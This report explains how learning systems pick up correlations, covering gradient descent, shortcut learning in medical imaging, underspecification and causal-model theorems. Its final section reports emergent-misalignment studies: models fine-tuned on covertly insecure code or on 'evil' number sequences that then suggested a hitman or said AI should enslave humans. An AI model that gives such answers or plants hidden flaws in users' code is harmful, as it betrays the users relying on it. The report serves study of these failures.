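# Unplanned behaviour in systems that learn from correlations, and whether it can be controlled

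## How systems learn correlations, and what counts as unplanned behaviour

Unplanned behaviour in a machine is behaviour that no designer specified. Every complicated machine shows some of it, but it matters more in artificial intelligence because engineers do not write down how a modern AI system should respond to each situation. They build a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers, and let a training procedure set those numbers from examples or from a score. Pomeroy and Whiting, in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, quote Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, comparing this to raising a tiger cub. People choose the cub's experiences but do not know what sort of adult it will become. The comparison leaves out that engineers, unlike tiger keepers, can read every number in the network and run the training again,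 although the numbers are hard to understand.

Such a machine can be called a correlation-learning system, since its behaviour comes from statistical regularities in data or in reward. In statistics, a "correlation network" is a graph in which each node is a variable, such as the activity of a gene, and a line joins two variables whose values tend to rise and fall together. The term is not a standard name for a correlation-learning system.

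### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the outputs a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Simple units connect the inputs to the outputs. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after some further transformation. Training changes only the weights. A network with random weights gives meaningless scores, but changing the weights may enable it to tell cats from dogs.

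Training improves the weights by reducing the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. A common choice is the squared error, half the square of the difference between the right answer and the output. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the step depends on a small constant, the learning rate, usually written η. Training repeats this step over many examples, without anyone stating a rule for recognising a cat.

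### Two rules that make "learning correlations" exact

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the older rule in 1949, as a hypothesis about nerve cells: when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. For artificial units the usual formula is

Δw = η · x · y

where x is the activity of the sending unit, y the activity of the receiving unit and Δw the change in the weight between them. Over many examples the weight grows in proportion to the average product of the two activities, which is large when the units are active together. (Hebb's own version was stricter. The first cell has to take part in firing the second, so it must fire slightly earlier, and the formula keeps only the coincidence.)

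Hebb's rule uses no correct answer and has no stopping condition. With a single input x = 2, an output y = w · x, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, the weight grows by 40 per cent a step, to 1.4, then 1.96, and so on. Practical versions therefore add some limit. With many inputs that average zero, the weights come to point along the first principal component, which is the combination in which the inputs vary most strongly together.

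The other rule does have a right answer, the target t. It comes from applying gradient descent on the squared error to a linear model, one whose output is just the weighted sum y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … :

Δwᵢ = η · xᵢ · (t − y)

With the same starting numbers and a target of 6, the error is 4 and the weight moves from 1 to 1.8, then to 2.28, then to about 2.57. It settles at 3, where the output is 6 and the error has gone. Averaged over a whole dataset, with angle brackets for the average, the rule becomes

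Δwᵢ = η · ( ⟨xᵢt⟩ − Σⱼ⟨xᵢxⱼ⟩wⱼ ) = η · ⟨xᵢ(t − y)⟩

The first term in the middle expression measures how strongly input i correlates with the answer. The sum after it subtracts the part of that correlation that the current weights already account for. Each weight therefore changes by the correlation between its input and the remaining error, and learning stops once no input correlates with that error.

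Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, describe gradient descent in linear networks of any depth using the same two quantities, an input-output correlation matrix and an input correlation matrix. With one layer of weights, their equation reduces to the rule above. They use "correlation" to mean a sum of products, whereas the textbook correlation coefficient first subtracts the averages and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. Under either definition, the rule has no term for cause. An input that merely accompanies the right answer gains weight as readily as one that causes it, so a network can come to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training but not in use.

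### What deep networks add

A deep network has hidden layers of units between its input and output. If those units only multiply and add, the extra layers do not let the network represent anything new, because any such stack is equivalent to a single layer of weights. They still change how learning proceeds, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) also stresses in its review of the theory.

Saxe and colleagues worked out that course exactly for a network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs. They split the input-output correlations into modes, each of them a pattern of inputs that goes with a pattern of outputs, and gave each mode a strength s. For suitable small starting weights, the part u of a mode that the network has so far captured obeys

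τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

with τ equal to one divided by the learning rate. Growth is slow while u is close to zero, fast in the middle and slow again as u nears s, and the time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/s. A regularity four times as strong takes about a quarter of the time. Performance can therefore stay flat for a long stretch and then improve abruptly, although the update rule has been the same throughout. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field from the first perceptrons onwards, describes the process as building up the correlation matrix mode by mode. If the hidden layer has too few units to hold every mode, the network ends up with the strongest ones and loses the rest.

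Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulations on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 features that followed a branching family tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights closely followed the predicted curves. A network with nonlinear units did too, but Saxe and colleagues warn that its agreement with the formula probably depends on the problem.

Practical networks are nonlinear. A typical hidden unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, which lets the network represent relationships that a linear model cannot. Suppose the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 when both or neither are. If all four settings are equally common, neither switch alone is correlated with the answer, and a linear model with a constant term can do no better than answer one half every time. A network with two hidden units can get all four right.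 One unit outputs the number of switches that are on, the other outputs that number minus one (or zero if that is negative), and the final unit subtracts twice the second from the first.

Deep networks use a modified form of the update rule. Each weight still moves by the product of the activity coming into it and an error signal, which the procedure passes back through the later layers. But training also shapes the activities in the hidden layers, so the last layer picks up correlations between the answer and features that nobody chose and that often have no name. "Correlation" is therefore only a loose word for what the weights store. "Statistical dependence among learned features" would be more accurate, but it is cumbersome.

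### Training stages and three kinds of self-learning

Developers usually train a large language model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most data. The network predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous collection of text, and the loss is high whenever it gave a low probability to the word that came next. People wrote most of that text, which is why Bengio speaks of systems that learn to imitate humans. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as good answers to customers' questions. It starts from the pretrained weights, so it modifies existing behaviour.

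Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of correct answers. The model tries something, receives a score, and is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. In the simplest version, each update moves the weights in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, scaled by its reward minus the average reward. The model is therefore also learning from a correlation, in this case between actions and reward.

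The idea dates from the start of the field, when Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a "child machine" in which a reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur and a punishment signal makes them less likely. He had built one and taught it a few things, but said his teaching method was too unorthodox for this to count as a real success. He also noted that a teacher with no other channel can convey roughly no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given, so he wanted to add instructions in some language.

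"Self-learning" has several meanings, with different consequences for control. In the broadest sense, a system is self-learning if it fits a fixed dataset without a person writing the rules. Its developers can finish training it, test it and release it with the weights frozen.

A system that learns from trial and reward is self-learning in a stronger sense, because its own actions determine what data it gets. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes an early case, a checkers program at IBM that scored possible moves by a weighted list of factors, such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weighting correlated best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

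The strongest sense covers systems whose weights keep changing after release as they learn from users or their surroundings. A test done before release therefore describes a system that will soon change. A chatbot that remembers a customer's name is not necessarily such a system, because the software often stores the name as text and supplies it again as input without changing the weights.

### Designed, anticipated, wanted

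People call a machine's behaviour unplanned when it surprises them, when they dislike it, or when nobody built it in. Any one of these can be true without the others. In this report, unplanned behaviour means behaviour that no designer specified, whether or not anyone anticipated or wanted it.

Nobody specifies each output of a neural network, so the definition must be refined or it will cover everything the network does. Whether behaviour counts as unplanned depends on how it is described. The makers of a spam filter specified that it should remove advertising. If it also removes most emails from one foreign university, that pattern is unplanned, even though the same weights produced every deletion.

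Surprise is a poor test of whether behaviour was unplanned, because it depends on how much the observer knows and how hard they have thought. Turing said machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. The program did no learning, and Turing had designed every step, but an outsider could not predict its behaviour. Behaviour that is anticipated but not designed is just as common. For emergent abilities, which are skills that large models have and smaller ones lack, the question is whether anyone anticipated them, not whether anyone designed them.

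| Case | Designed? | Anticipated? | Wanted? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A winning checkers tactic that nobody taught | No | No | Yes | Unplanned, not deviant |
| A spam filter loses a few genuine letters, as its makers expected | No | Yes | No, but they tolerate it | Unplanned; deviant above the tolerated rate |
| A programming bug | By the code, not by the programmer | Usually not | No | Unplanned and deviant, but not learned |
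| A stray electrical fault flips a digit in memory | No | At most as a rate | No | Unplanned and deviant, but not learned |
| A fraudster has a chatbot write a scam letter | Letter-writing, yes | Usually | By the fraudster | Misuse; deviant if the developer ruled it out |

A bug is hard to classify because the code specifies the behaviour but the programmer did not intend it. "Designed" has to mean intended, so the behaviour was not designed. Someone can find the faulty line and correct it, whereas a learned fault may be spread over millions of weights. A bug in the loss or the reward leads to a learned fault, because training then works as it should but towards the wrong objective.

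Turing distinguished two kinds of mistake. An "error of functioning" is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine depart from its design. An "error of conclusion" can arise only when the machine's outputs have meaning, as when a machine that is working correctly types a false sentence. He expected any machine that generalises from experience to make errors of conclusion now and then. Better hardware will help with the flipped digit, which is an error of functioning, but maintenance will not remove the lost letters, which are errors of conclusion.

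In misuse, the user intends the result. If the chatbot's designers meant it to write letters on request and set no limits, writing a fraudulent letter is not unplanned behaviour. If they trained it to refuse fraud and it writes the letter anyway, it departs from what they specified.

Deviant behaviour is unplanned behaviour that the designers or operators would not have accepted, so a claim that a system "misbehaved" is incomplete until it names the person or specification that sets the standard. No written specification covers every case, and one often has to ask what the people who wrote it would say if they saw the behaviour. They may disagree with each other, or with the people the system affects. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, observe that traditional software risk assessment mostly counted harm to the organisation that develops the system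 and gave much less attention to the communities the system affects. In one of their examples, the standard changes while the behaviour stays the same. A slightly inaccurate program for marking essays does little harm when it comments on ungraded homework, but a great deal when it grades a national examination.

### Wiener on purposes, Turing on the ignorant teacher

Control, in the sense that matters for safety, is the ability to keep behaviour within chosen limits, and it does not require predicting each action. Wiener was therefore too quick to take the checkers programs as evidence of a general danger. He wrote that their tactics could be quite unforeseen and that they "most definitely escape" from the completely effective control of their maker. The programmer could not foresee the moves and lost the game, but the program still made only legal moves, and anyone could stop it.

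Wiener's better argument is that a machine may act so fast, and so irrevocably, that its operators learn what is wrong only after the damage. An off switch does not help them if they do not know when to use it. His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that people using such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also gave an example that involves learning. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might achieve a victory under those rules that destroyed the country.

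A careful designer could in principle notice and correct a wrong purpose, but ten years earlier Turing had pointed to a difficulty that remains even when the purpose is right. He wrote that in ordinary computing the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher of a learning machine, however, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able "to some extent" to predict what the pupil will do. Both observations remain true. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher, and thought there were probably a very large number of satisfactory solutions. A teacher who knows only that the pupil has passed therefore does not know which solution it has found.

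## Why training data do not settle what a model learns

Turing's teacher knows that the pupil has passed but not which solution it has found. Developers who test a neural network in the usual way are in the same position. They set aside a random sample of their examples, train the network on the rest, and count its errors on the sample. A low count is good evidence that the network will do well on more data from the same source, but poor evidence about data from anywhere else, because two rules can agree on all the data from one source and disagree on data from another.

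### A cause and a marker

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how ill a patient is from two numbers. One of them, a, measures a real cause, such as fluid in the lungs, and to keep things simple the severity of the illness equals a. The other, b, is a marker, say a code that the admissions desk enters on a form, and in this hospital's records it always equals 3a. A linear model gives the output y = w₁a + w₂b. Since b is 3a, the output is (w₁ + 3w₂)a, and the model fits every record perfectly whenever

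w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. The pair (1, 0) uses only the cause, and the pair (0, ⅓) uses only the marker. No number of additional records from the same hospital can distinguish between these pairs.

Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, still ends at one particular pair of weights. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so w₂ always moves three times as far as w₁. If both weights start at zero, they keep the ratio 1 to 3 and end at (0.1, 0.3). The marker then contributes 90 per cent of the output. At a hospital that leaves the code blank, b is zero and the prediction falls to 0.1a, a tenth of the correct value.

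In problems of this kind, gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact in its analysis of a simple network. With the desk's data, the sum is 0.1, against 1 for the pair of weights that uses only the cause. Small weights have nothing to do with causation. Which fit has the smallest weights depends even on the units of measurement. If the desk used a scale on which b was a tenth of a, the marker would supply about 1 per cent of the output.

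What the model learns also depends on its starting weights. The same procedure takes weights of (0.6, −0.2) to (0.7, 0.1) and weights of (−0.6, 0.2) to (−0.5, 0.5). Both resulting models fit the hospital's records perfectly. Without the marker, the first predicts 70 per cent of the true severity and the second predicts a negative number.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

The marker is a shortcut because it predicts severity in the training data but not at a hospital that leaves the code blank. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem, and that animals and students may also learn shortcuts.

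Underspecification means that many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently on other data. It is a property of the whole training set-up (the data, the type of model and the procedure), whereas a shortcut is a single feature. The two-number example has both, but either can occur without the other.

A model can learn a shortcut even without underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show. If so, the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink, and every retraining on the same data will tend to produce the same fault.

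Underspecification can occur even when the data contain no misleading feature, as in the early days of an epidemic. In the standard model, the number of infected people at first grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate the difference between β and 1/D, but not either value separately. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both grow at 0.2 a day, but the model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak of the first and under 5 per cent at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, which epidemic it forecast depended on the initial value they gave D.

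### Asthma as a sign of low risk

A shortcut can be a true statement about the records. In the mid-1990s a large project in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

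Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the project nevertheless rejected the neural networks. A less accurate system, which wrote out its rules in readable form, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients' death rate low.

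The records show how often asthma patients die when doctors treat them as usual. Whether to send them home depends on how often they would die there, which the records cannot show because doctors rarely did so. A model that makes the error scores better on records set aside at random, so testing on them does not expose it.

Nobody could look inside the neural networks to check whether they had learned the same pattern about asthma. Caruana and colleagues call it certain that they had, and it is at least very likely, because the logistic regression had learned it too. The deciding problem was the possibility of similar patterns that the researchers had not found, since they knew several ways to fix the one about asthma. For instance, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive care.

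Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a model on 14,199 patients from the same project, using a method that lets a doctor inspect every term as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the other methods they tried, and it again rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. A doctor can delete or redraw such a term. Caruana (2022) pointed out in the slides for a talk that whether it needs deleting depends on the use, since the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care.

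### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

The pneumonia model received 46 named features, whereas an X-ray network receives thousands of pixels, and its shortcut may be something that no person has noticed. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

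Much of the higher figure came from telling the hospitals apart. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH, so a trivial model that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that information is useless, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from both. It used, among other things, the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

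A network that can recognise the hospital may not use that ability when it diagnoses pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues drew five training groups with 10,000 patients from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5 per cent in every group, and the groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
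|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network performed better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on images from Indiana. Since the researchers changed nothing else, this is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, which could have many causes. The Indiana figures are imprecise, however, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia (the interval for 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730). The network trained on the full pooled data, including the shortcut, still had a higher AUC in Indiana than networks trained on either hospital alone (0.815, against 0.725 and 0.756), so it had evidently learned something about lungs as well.

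Early systems for detecting Covid-19 in X-rays were a more extreme case. Many took their Covid images from one collection and their healthy images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections, however trivial, perfectly predicted which images showed Covid. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system from 408 Covid images, gathered from publications and websites, and 112,120 others from the NIH. It lost half its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

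They then swapped the left-right markers between a Covid image and a healthy one. This shifted the network's predictions toward the class each marker came from, by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the picture also raised the predicted odds of Covid. Using simpler networks or stricter labels did not improve results on the outside images, so neither the size of the network nor a difference in what counted as Covid explains the drop in performance.

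They found that networks trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did badly on images from elsewhere. The network could detect a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so a model that used either as a shortcut might pass a test at a new hospital without having learned to recognise the disease.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes shortcut learning as a major reason why a systematic review, a year into the pandemic, found many models but a lack of clinically usable ones. How the data are assembled matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each built to detect one kind of shortcut. In tests with these networks, sharpness and contrast alone separated Covid from healthy images in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists,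 but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result covers only the shortcuts for which someone has built a detector.

### Changing only the random seed

If underspecification is common in practice, training the same network twice should produce two models with equal test scores but different behaviour elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues checked this by changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random parts of training.

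Researchers trained an image network, ResNet-50, fifty times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The fifty models averaged 75.9 per cent correct on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the data had forced every model to learn the same shortcut, all fifty would have lost a similar amount of accuracy. A model's score on ordinary images also gave almost no indication of how well it would do, compared with the others, on pixelated ones.

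Language models showed the same pattern in their gender associations. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model of 340 million weights, five times with different seeds, and fine-tuned each of the five models twenty times. One task was to judge how similar two sentences are. All hundred models did about equally well on the standard test, with scores that correlated with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and measured how closely each model's associations followed the actual share of women in each profession. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and had little to do with accuracy, so a model does not need strong gender associations to do the task well.

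The evidence was weaker in some other cases. Ten networks for classifying skin conditions varied more on particular skin types than overall, but chance could account for most of that variation. For networks that diagnose eye disease in diabetics, the extra variation on images from an unfamiliar camera was harder to attribute to chance. D'Amour and colleagues argue that their method understates the problem, because engineers make many choices besides the seed, such as the learning rate and how to represent the data, and each choice may lead to a different model.

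All these networks date from 2020 or earlier, and much larger ones have replaced them. In the study, scale made the typical model much more robust, but results still varied with the seed. A bigger image network, pretrained on a far larger collection, got 55.5 per cent of the pixelated images right, compared with 19.7 per cent for the smaller one. On images with reduced contrast, the standard deviation of its results across seeds was 1.9 points, about twenty times that on ordinary images.

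### Must a system that learns correlations fail?

Cases like these encourage a general argument:

1. Training fits statistical regularities and nothing else.
2. A trained network therefore contains no information about causes.
3. Without information about causes, a system gives wrong answers when conditions change.
4. So the network must fail when conditions change.

The opening premise is broadly right, since the update rule has no term for cause. But it does not follow that there is "no information about causes", because regularities can carry such information if the data come from varied conditions. In the two-number example, suppose a second hospital's records have b equal to 2a. A perfect fit now requires both w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and the only solution is (1, 0). With the same gradient descent, the marker's share of the output falls from 90 per cent to zero.

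The claim about changing conditions is also too broad. A model with the weights (0.1, 0.3) stays correct for patients far sicker than any in the training data, as long as the desk keeps entering 3a. It fails only when a change breaks the link between the marker and the illness.

A narrower version of that claim is true, and Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved it. They describe the world as a causal network: variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each value of a variable given its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, as a drug might remove a disease, and leaves the other mechanisms alone. An agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, which earns it a utility U. Its regret is what it loses compared with the best possible policy:

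δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | the agent's policy]

Suppose the agent has no regret after any local intervention, meaning one that replaces the value v of a variable with some f(v) regardless of the other variables, or after any random mixture of such interventions. Then, by the theorem, the agent's decisions determine all the arrows and probabilities of the causal network for the variables that influence the utility. If the regret δ is small instead of zero, the decisions determine an approximate network, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ.

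The proof works by finding the points at which the best decision switches. For example, suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which is worth 3 in rain and −1 when it is dry. The ordinary chance of rain is q, but an experimenter leaves the weather alone only with probability p and makes it rain with probability 1 − p. Carrying the umbrella is then worth p(4q − 1) + 3(1 − p) on average. If an ideal decision-maker stops carrying it once p exceeds 5/6, that expression must be zero at p = 5/6, which gives q = 0.1. The experimenter can therefore learn the ordinary chance of rain by watching when the behaviour changes. With enough interventions on enough variables, the same method also recovers the arrows.

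The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the variables that matter for the utility, as the umbrella does not affect the rain. This covers diagnosis and classification but excludes driving a car. Richens and Everitt expect that the result extends to such cases but did not prove it.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. If one decision were always best, an agent could be robust without learning anything.
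- The variables have finitely many values and include every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. Since this makes its task easier, whatever knowledge it needs here it also needs when nobody tells it.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments, which leaves out finely balanced ones where a variable has no effect on the average utility.

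The most demanding condition is robustness to interventions on every relevant variable. No finite series of tests can establish that, and the theorem does not show that any existing network has it. Here, "has learned a causal model" means only that an outsider could work out the causal network from the agent's decisions, whether or not the agent stores a diagram or reasons with one.

The theorem supports only part of the general argument. It shows that a system whose decisions do not reflect the causes must go badly wrong after some intervention, as the X-ray networks did. But the proof assumes nothing about training or architecture, so it gives no reason to think that a neural network cannot acquire the necessary information. Richens and Everitt point to a small language model that other researchers had trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had formed an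 internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data.

How much causal knowledge a system needs depends on its task. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports a similar theorem for agents that pursue goals. It also shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate result does not need to learn how its actions change the world. A spam filter, for example, may never need the causal knowledge that a medical adviser needs.

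A learner with unlimited records from one unchanging source can find out exactly how symptoms and diseases go together and still be unable to tell which causes which, because different causal relationships can produce the same records. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to cope with new conditions involves a hidden problem of causal discovery, which the learner can solve only with data from varied conditions, with experiments, or with outside assumptions.

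### Training for stable features

Several remedies based on this reasoning use data from more than one environment, such as several hospitals, to keep only features whose relation to the answer is the same in all of them. The best known is invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed in 2019. It looks for a representation of the input for which the same final rule is best in every environment.

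Ordinary training on pooled data sometimes achieves this on its own, as it did with the two hospitals above. An invariant method is useful when the marker carries information that the cause lacks. Suppose severity is now the cause a plus unpredictable variation of variance 1, and the marker b is severity plus an error whose variance is 0.5 in one hospital and 1.5 in another. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both produces the prediction 0.5a + 0.5b, with an average squared error of 0.5. An invariant method ignores the marker, because its best weight differs between the hospitals, and predicts severity from a alone, with an error of 1. In a third hospital where the marker's error has variance 9, the ordinary model's error rises to 2.5, while the invariant model's stays at 1. But the ordinary model is more accurate until that variance exceeds 3, twice the highest value in the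 training data.

Invariance therefore protects a model against large changes in conditions at the expense of some accuracy, and when the changes are moderate, the loss can exceed the benefit. Experimental results have mostly been disappointing. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who developed invariant risk minimisation, compared it and several other methods with ordinary training on several collections of images, tuning all of them with equal care. On average, ordinary training did about as well as any of the other methods.

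Such methods cannot work on some datasets. DeGrave and colleagues note that one popular family of them tries to remove from the network all information about where an image came from. When all Covid images come from one collection and all healthy ones from another, this would also remove the information the network needs to make the diagnosis.

A simpler remedy is to balance the training data better. The experiment by Zech and colleagues is a fair test of this, since the network and the number of patients were the same throughout. Equalising the pneumonia rates across the training hospitals gave the best result in Indiana, an AUC of 0.732 against 0.641 to 0.703, although the intervals overlap. It also lowered the score at the training hospitals, where the shortcut had helped the networks trained on unbalanced data.

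Whether a fix lowers test accuracy depends largely on which problem it addresses. Removing the ink from photographs of skin lesions discards information that helps on the test set. If the set-up is underspecified, some equally accurate model does not use the unwanted feature, and a constraint only has to select it. D'Amour and colleagues found an example in a network that predicts kidney injury from the records of 703,782 American patients. Doctors order most blood tests in the morning and extra ones at other hours for patients who worry them, so the time of a test reflects hospital routine as well as the condition of the kidneys. When the researchers shifted the times in the test data, the models got worse, some much more than others. A model trained without time stamps scored as well on the ordinary test as those that had them.

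That repair required someone to suspect the time stamps. A developer also cannot rely on one demanding test to find the sound model among a hundred equally accurate ones. D'Amour and colleagues tested their hundred BERT models, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, for different shortcuts. A model's result on one kind of test mostly gave little indication of its result on another.

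## Why narrow training can change behaviour across the board

BERT models that did equally well on the task they had learned could still behave differently on other inputs. For a large language model, those other inputs include almost any request a user might type. A developer who fine-tunes such a model on a small dataset specifies how it should handle one kind of request and expects the rest of its behaviour to stay roughly the same. But in early 2025, researchers trained a chatbot to write unsafe code, and it began to praise Nazis and recommend murder. They used the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task unrelated to most of that behaviour.

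### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming tasks. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning. For example, one user wanted a function that copies a file. The answer copied the file but also set its permissions so that anyone on the computer could read or change it. The users had not asked for flaws or mentioned security.

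After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on tasks it had not seen. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well it fitted human values and one for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 on values.

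By this measure, 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the figure was about 50 per cent. One misaligned answer advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman, another suggested expired medicines to someone who was bored, and a third said that AI should enslave humans.

The 20 per cent figure applies to eight questions that the researchers had selected. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions, fixed in advance. Most of the time, then, the model still gave acceptable answers. The researchers had trained the model to write insecure code, but they had not planned its advice about the hitman.

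### What the controls show

Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of comparison model, and none showed similar misalignment. They trained one copy on secure code to test whether fine-tuning on any code would damage the model. They trained others to comply with harmful requests, to test whether weaker safety training was enough. The third kind learned from the same insecure code, but in conversations where the user openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security.

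The last comparison is the most informative, because the code was the same and only the request differed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's perceived intent. It is malicious to slip security flaws into an unsuspecting user's program, but not to supply them for a class. In human writing, sabotage tends to appear alongside other kinds of malice, and a system trained to predict that writing can learn the pattern, so "perceived" need not mean that the network forms an opinion of anybody.

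Later work found misalignment in this control too. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retested GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code that users had openly requested. The model seemed harmless on the ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers at a significant rate when the prompt contained cues from the training data, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

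Nadaf tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and found the opposite of what was expected. Copies trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for copies trained on openly requested insecure code. The stated purpose still affected learning. For 69 per cent of the 75 groups of test prompts, the first training step on unrequested flaws moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the first step on requested ones did, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the total movement. Intent probably contributes to the effect, but an innocent explanation in the prompt does not reliably prevent it.

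### Numbers, base models and early stopping

Misalignment can also come from training data that contain neither code nor advice. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then deleted that instruction and fine-tuned another copy on the 14,927 resulting sequences, in which numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, were common. The new copy gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples. Copies trained on sequences from an uninstructed GPT-4o, or from one told to be helpful, gave almost no misaligned answers.

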